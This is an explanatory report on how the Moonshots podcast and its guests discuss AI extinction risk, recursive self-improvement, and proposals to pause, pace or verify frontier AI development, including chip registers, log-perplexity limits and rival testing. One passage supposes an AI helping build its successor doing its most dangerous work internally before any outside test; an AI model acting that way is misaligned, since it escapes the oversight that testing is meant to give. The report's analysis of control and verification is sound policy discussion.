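He told Shapira that he had reached 50% a couple of years earlier, so he probably held a similar view when he recorded EP 114 with Diamandis in August 2024. According to the show's description of Moonshots' *Humanoid Robots, the Job Market & Mass Automation* (2024), the two discussed his paper "How to Think About AI" and what the world must do to make AI safe. The description doesn't mention extinction or an estimate. The title is about robots and jobs, and the last of the three chapters is "Open Source AI for All."

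The same is true of how PHD Ventures presented him on the panel in June 2026. The description of EP #262 introduces him as the founder of Intelligent Internet and lists Anthropic's share offering, an executive order on AI and ChatGPT's billionth user as topics. He may well bring up his fears on air, and he is open about them elsewhere. But someone who read only the episode descriptions would not learn that one of the show's cheerful regulars thinks humanity has an even chance of being wiped out.

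### Musk and Schmidt on self-improvement

At the Abundance360 summit in March 2026, Diamandis asked Elon Musk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors. This matters to the argument for existential risk because a flaw in one generation's goals could pass to the next while people check less and less of the work.

In Moonshots' *Elon Musk* (2026), EP #239, Musk said that each model already helps build the next, with humans "gradually getting less and less in the loop." He expected full automation by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Diamandis asked whether a hard takeoff would follow, meaning progress so fast that people would have little time to react. "We're in the hard takeoff," Musk replied. Diamandis said "Okay," and Musk went on to talk about daily breakthroughs and his own model's weakness at coding.

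A few minutes later Diamandis suggested that humans would soon be a "microscopic minority" of the intelligence on the planet. Musk agreed and extended the claim to the solar system. Diamandis asked how many years ahead Musk could make predictions, instead of the obvious question of why the majority would keep doing what the minority wanted. Musk predicted an economy ten times larger within ten years.

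Diamandis did ask about social dangers. He brought up several years of civil unrest and wondered whether democracy could keep up with the "supersonic tsunami." Musk said nobody can predict what happens in a singularity and added that the singularity is Grok's logo, which Diamandis complimented.

In the middle of an answer about incomes, Musk volunteered that things might go wrong. He warned against complacency and put the chance of a great future at "probably 80%," maybe more, close to the odds he had given in 2024. Diamandis replied that new companies would compete and drive prices down. Musk later credited Diamandis with his change of attitude, saying, "I've just decided to be more optimistic." He did not say that anyone had made progress on controlling AI, and Diamandis did not ask about it.

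The interview lasted 24 minutes in front of business leaders, a setting poorly suited to cross-examination. There was still time to discuss Musk's back pain and miniature woolly mammoths as pets.

Eric Schmidt was on stage at the same summit for 44 minutes in EP #241. An episode index for Moonshots lists the main topics as recursive self-improvement, energy and competition between the United States and China. PHD Ventures' description adds "steering ASI to American values" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). That is closer to alignment, but it is about whose values the system should have and assumes that somebody can steer it. Neither listing includes loss of control. Schmidt has given Diamandis warnings in private, though. On EP #177, Diamandis reported Schmidt's view that people will not change course until a disaster on the scale of two or three out of ten "scares the daylights out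 of us."

### Who gets the invitation

PHD Ventures lists 29 episodes between #234 and #263, from March to June 2026. The guests it names include the chief executives of Uber, the chipmaker Cerebras, Blitzy and the de-extinction company Colossal, as well as Musk, Schmidt, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Kotler and the longevity researcher David Sinclair. Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, came to debate job losses and basic income. None of the named guests is known mainly for arguing that humans could go extinct, and the listing includes none of the best-known people who warn of extinction or loss of control: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Roman Yampolskiy, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell or Max Tegmark.

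Part of the explanation is that many of these interviews come from Abundance360, which books people who run companies. Three months are also a small part of the show's run, which began in 2022, and the show has hosted at least one eminent scientist who takes the risk of extinction seriously.

Geoffrey Hinton appeared with Kurzweil on the 29-minute Moonshots EP 95, *Ray Kurzweil & Geoff Hinton Debate the Future of AI* (2024), in March 2024, a month before he said he thought the risk was above 50%. He gave even odds of superintelligence within five to 20 years and worried that AI would have no incentive to merge with humanity. Two minutes after that question came up, the discussion had turned to creativity, and it then moved to consciousness and immortality. Hinton pressed hardest on another danger of misuse, that of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. He said a criminal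 group could retrain one to do harm for about $1 million.

Guests who build AI discuss safety too. Moonshots' *Mustafa Suleyman* (2025), a December interview with the head of Microsoft AI, has a chapter of nearly nine minutes on alignment and containment. Suleyman knows the subject well, but he leads a team trying to build superintelligence, so he is unlikely to argue that nobody should.

Mostaque faced a direct challenge on Into the Impossible, where Brian Keating put him opposite Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who wants the work stopped. Yampolskiy used the 50% estimate to question Mostaque's enthusiasm for open models. If the product has even odds of killing eight billion people, he asked, why give it to every psychopath? "How is that going to improve safety?" Mostaque said he would agree with that, "but then on the flip side, it's coming anyway."

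## What does the show say about pausing and regulating AI?

The panel's usual reason for rejecting a pause is the answer Mostaque gave Yampolskiy, "It's coming anyway". In the spring of 2026, the panellists mostly agreed that no lab could slow down while its rivals kept going, though Blundin wanted governments to write rules within months. By November, Diamandis was asking the labs to agree on common limits.

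### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety protocols that outside experts could audit. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI, signed it, as did Musk and Harari. By 31 March, Anton Troynikov of the start-up Chroma and Flo Crivello of Lindy AI were debating it on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*.

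No major lab paused. Wissner-Gross, who knows the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark, takes this as proof that pausing cannot work. In episode 235, *Financializing Super Intelligence, Amazon's $50B Late Fee* (2026), he said that safety had not caught up in the meantime ("Not at all") and that the letter had, if anything, sped up work on capabilities.

This shows only that the letter failed to bring about a pause. Because no lab stopped, we don't know what six months would have achieved. Wissner-Gross named no lab that sped up because of the letter, and the labs already had an obvious reason to hurry that spring, since ChatGPT's success had just shown how large the market was.

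### The competitive trap

In Moonshots' *Anthropic vs. The Pentagon, Claude Outpaces ChatGPT, and Consulting Gets Replaced* (2026), EP 234, Blundin gave the usual explanation for why labs don't slow down. He had interviewed Sam Altman at MIT about three years earlier, and Altman had told him that he would prefer AI to go slower, but "it can't go slower because it's competitive." Diamandis laughed, and Ismail said of Altman, "He's the guy pushing it." Blundin replied that Altman had argued that his slowing down would change nothing, which Diamandis thought was fair.

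Suppose two labs each decide every month whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets 3 points a month, because they share the market and have time for safety work. If both race, each gets 1, because neither gains ground and the danger grows. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A lab therefore scores higher by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 point, although both would prefer 3. Promising to slow down doesn't change this, because each lab would still score higher by breaking its promise.

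A verified agreement would change the incentives, because each lab could stop on condition that the other had stopped. Over a year, two labs that complied would earn 36 points each. A lab that cheated would earn 4 points a month until inspectors caught it, then 1 a month once its rival had started racing again. If they caught it after two months, it would end the year with 18 points. Cheating would earn more than complying only if it stayed hidden for more than eight months.

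The points are invented, and the example leaves out the important possibility that AI systems start designing their own successors. A secret lead of a few months might then be worth far more than 4 points a month, and inspectors would have to be much quicker. They would at least know where to look, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, and one company, TSMC, makes about two thirds of them. Small models, which Mostaque thinks are catching up, would be harder to police.

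When the panellists say a pause can't work, they nearly always mean a pause by one lab or one country. They are right about that, but the 2023 letter asked for a different kind of pause.

### Anthropic gives way

The panel had two examples of the trap in the first week of March 2026. On EP 234, Diamandis reported that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove safeguards against using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was refusing, with $200 million in contracts at stake. Wissner-Gross said Anthropic had good intentions and expected a friendly settlement. Ismail wished the two sides had argued in private. By EP 235, three days later, Anthropic and the Pentagon had not settled, and OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon.

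Ismail also called for a "Bretton Woods type convention" on AI, after the 1944 conference at which 44 countries agreed on rules for the post-war monetary system. He had little hope of one because he thinks governments are not ready, willing or able to deal with AI. Diamandis had just told him that 88 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had signed a declaration on AI in New Delhi. Diamandis said it covers sharing AI with poorer countries, publishing data on how people use it, and judging it by its benefits to health and education. Countries could do all of that without falling behind in the AI race, so their signatures are little evidence of whether they would accept limits.

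EP 235 opened with Anthropic's retreat from its safety policy. Diamandis said the company was dropping a 2023 pledge not to train advanced AI unless it could guarantee safety, because holding back made no sense while everyone else rushed ahead. He found this "concerning", since many people had considered Anthropic the most responsible lab, and said it could be a slippery slope. But he also said there was "no credible mechanism to slow the race right now", and a few minutes later he called the new policy "more honest". He wondered whether safety might emerge as AI developed. Ismail said he saw no mechanism for that. Diamandis answered that nobody had seen the mechanism behind AI's other emergent abilities either. That is true, but the fact that other abilities emerged is not a reason to expect that safety will.

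Blundin was the panellist who asked for regulation. He compared Anthropic with Google, which he said had given up "don't be evil" one product at a time. He said Amodei wanted rules and was angry that, without them, he had to weaken his own standards. Blundin expected abundance within ten years, but for the next three he predicted "massive job loss, total confusion" and AI companies using people's private information to sell them things, with no regulation to stop them. He thought that by the end of 2026 anyone working with an AI agent would be able to create a virus or a nuclear weapon. He thought NATO, the United Nations or Congress had perhaps a few months to start registering AI agents, their uses and the chips they run on. Ismail called those "probably the three most toothless entities on the planet today."

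Blundin warned of misuse and upheaval, and he did not mention an AI escaping control. Still, inspectors verifying a pause would need the kind of chip register he proposed. He compared the labs to American football teams whose coaches once paid players to injure the opposing quarterback, until the league decided the practice was bad for business. The comparison is good because a rule that binds every team puts none at a disadvantage. But the league could fine any team that broke the rule, and no authority has that power over both American and Chinese labs.

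Wissner-Gross said that no single lab could ever have guaranteed safety. He expects safety to come from competition and a balance of power between labs, and perhaps between nations. He argued that aligning a superintelligence takes "an entire civilization."

Competition makes some products safer. Airlines have reason to avoid crashes because passengers hear about them and can switch to another airline, but that incentive depends on most passengers surviving, so it would not help with an accident that killed everyone. A balance of power between AI systems could help if some of them were on humanity's side, but labs that train their models in similar ways may build the same flaw into all of them. And if alignment takes a whole civilisation, treaties and laws are among the ways a civilisation acts, so his argument supports an international agreement at least as well as a race.

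He also said that alignment and capabilities are "inseparable". If he is right, a pause would hold back safety research too. He has a point, since researchers learn more about a dangerous behaviour once a model is capable of it. But they also have plenty to study in existing models. On EP 248, Wissner-Gross himself praised new work in which Anthropic used a weaker model to supervise the alignment of a stronger one. Researchers could continue experiments like that during a pause on training larger models.

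### Violence and the pause movement

Moonshots (2026) recorded EP 248 a week after the first attack on Altman's house. Diamandis said that the suspect had carried a manifesto with a kill list and the home addresses of AI executives, and that a gunman had fired at the house three days later. Altman responded that the fear of AI was justified, that he owned his mistakes, and that he wanted people to calm down while the debate continued.

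Wissner-Gross told Altman to stay strong. He said it went without saying that the violence was "completely unacceptable," but spent most of his answer attacking the idea of a pause. He said the "pause AI crowd" should itself be paused, or perhaps stopped, or "maybe even deleted." He was presumably joking about buttons on a machine, but it was a poor joke to make about people in a conversation about a kill list.

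The panel distinguished violence from calls for a pause, but only in passing. Nobody pointed out that people can seek a pause peacefully, through letters, votes and laws. The suspect's presence on a Discord server does not show that its other members approved of the attack, and the panel offered no evidence that anyone there had encouraged him. Altman made this distinction more clearly than his defenders did, condemning the attack while taking the fear behind it seriously.

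Ismail was more sympathetic to the public. He said a backlash follows when a technology feels uncontrollable and unequally distributed, and he asked people to look for an outcome in which everyone wins. Wissner-Gross argued that if one company or country paused, the others would race ahead and the one that had stopped would then rush to catch up. Another panellist compared a pause to what he called George W. Bush's ban on stem cell research, after which, he said, the United States fell from first place to eighth and the work moved abroad. Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research but did not ban the research. The example also involves only one country acting alone, not a pause coordinated between countries.

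The panel was just as impatient with limits on building data centres. Diamandis reported that voters in Festus, Missouri, had removed four council members who approved a $6 billion data centre, and that Maine's legislature had passed an 18-month moratorium on new ones. Wissner-Gross thought such bans would push computing into orbit. Blundin called Senator Bernie Sanders's attempt to stop data centre construction nationally "absolutely crazy" and praised New Hampshire for passing a right to compute. His solution was to make data centres generate their own power, which would deal with electricity bills but not with whether anyone can control the AI running in them.

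### An option to pause

In June Anthropic, a frontier lab, proposed something much closer to the verified agreement. Its essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, warned that AI might become able to design and develop its own successor sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The essay said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years before. Writing code is only part of research, so these figures are weaker evidence that AI could do the whole job.

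Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the *option* of slowing or pausing AI development, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026). Fortune (2026) overstated Anthropic's position when it described the company as urging an industry-wide pause. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic would not stop alone. It feared that a slowdown might let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically", which Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes with some sarcasm. Anthropic's research institute planned to study verification methods, such as audits and proof of what a data centre's chips have been doing, and to help build the systems that "a credible slowdown or pause would require" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

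Moonshots discussed the essay on EP 263, on 8 June. The proposal answers the objection Wissner-Gross made in April, because nobody would have to stop while others raced ahead. It also resembles Ismail's convention and needs the kind of register Blundin wanted. It doesn't resolve Ismail's doubt that governments would ever agree. Scientific American noted that Anthropic gave few specifics about its "global coordination mechanism". Santa Cruz Works' *AI Brake Check* treated a scenario from the Moonshots panel as the only concrete mechanism anyone had offered for a brake, but argued that nobody proposed so far could be trusted to control it. If the scenario does count as a concrete mechanism, the panel had made some progress since March, when Diamandis saw no credible one.

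The essay's timing made people suspicious because Anthropic, worth almost $1 trillion according to Fortune, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Santa Cruz Works argued that publishing alarming data about its own models made the company look trustworthy, and that calling for a pause had no downside for it because everyone involved knew the necessary global coordination wouldn't happen. A verified freeze would also benefit whichever lab was ahead when it began. These are good reasons not to treat the essay as a sacrifice, but they don't make its argument about verification wrong. Santa Cruz Works itself allowed that the essay could be both a sincere warning and good marketing.

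About a week later, the US government showed that it, at least, could act quickly. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3* (2026) describes the week of 16 June as the one in which the government "tried to take Fable away from Anthropic", using an export-control order against the company's new model. Moonshots covered the order on EP 265. Washington evidently had more power to act than Ismail had supposed, though an order against one American company doesn't slow its rivals.

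### The autumn slowdown debate

In September the pressure to slow down came from inside the labs. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the AI labs are gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported on 9 September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Two days later Moonshots released EP 288, "Should we slow down AI progress?"

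The same month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced over the previous few months that labs must improve their models more slowly, so that work on the risks could keep up. He did not ask them to stop, and he thought progress would still seem fast. He still believed AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and help create "a world of abundance". That made his case easy for Diamandis to accept, since Diamandis could support a slower pace without giving up anything he had promised his audience.

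### What Diamandis now asks for

In his November newsletter, Diamandis asks the labs to "pace the frontier", a phrase he takes from Amodei. He credits Harari with the idea that the problem is pace, and he wants deliberate pacing rather than a sudden stop. He gives the number of proposed steps as ten in his summary and eight in the heading above the list. One step is to publish the objectives that labs give their models, which would let outsiders see what a lab says it is aiming for but would not slow the labs down.

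He puts forward two mechanisms for the pacing itself. One comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who on 22 November published log-perplexity, his company's internal measure of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over every word in a test text. A lower figure means better prediction. A model that always gave the right word a 1 in 8 chance would have a perplexity of 8. Pachocki proposes that every lab track log-perplexity and commit not to cross agreed limits until people can monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a concrete milestone.

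Pachocki's limit is a concrete restriction, with a specific number and a condition for lifting it. It would work only if every lab used the same test text and reported honestly. It could also miss much of what makes newer models more capable. On EP 234, Wissner-Gross said that the field was "well past" the era in which progress came from scaling up pretraining, and that models had since improved through reasoning and by helping to produce their successors. If he is right, a lab could stay within Pachocki's limit and still get ahead of its competitors.

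Musk proposes the other mechanism, in which every frontier lab would test its rivals' models before release, on the theory that competitors are highly motivated to find each other's flaws. They probably are, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate those flaws to delay a rival's launch. A more serious problem is that a lab can use a model internally for months before release. An AI that was helping to build its own successor could do its most dangerous work before any rival had tested it.

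Diamandis also wants each lab to publish every quarter the share of its computing power that goes to alignment. He cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% for "superalignment", its programme for controlling systems smarter than people, but doesn't say what became of it. The pledge covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, less than a year later, both leaders of the superalignment team left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had at times struggled to get computing power. That history strengthens the case for disclosure, because regular figures would have exposed a shortfall much sooner. It also shows how little a voluntary pledge guarantees. If alignment and capabilities are as hard to separate as Wissner-Gross says, a lab could count a lot of ordinary product work as alignment.

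An independent alignment benchmark would let labs compete on safety as they now compete on coding. Diamandis lists some partial versions. The Future of Life Institute grades the companies, and in its summer 2026 edition Anthropic got the top mark, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI got an F, although its owner, Elon Musk, wants rivals to test each other's models. A test called MASK measures honesty, and Anthropic's Petri tool runs automated alignment audits. A poor score would embarrass a lab and might drive away customers, but it would not stop the lab from releasing a model.

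Under these steps, companies would publish, test and make commitments, but none of the steps would bind a company that refused. Pachocki's limits come closest because they define when a lab should stop, but a lab could still drop them under pressure, as Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge. Favaro and Clark made verification a condition of any pause, and Blundin wanted governments to step in.

Diamandis has changed his mind about slowing AI development, but not about pausing it. In March he regretted Anthropic's retreat but accepted it because he saw no way to slow the race. In November he treated slowing down as a choice the labs could make, and he told them what to measure and when to hold back.
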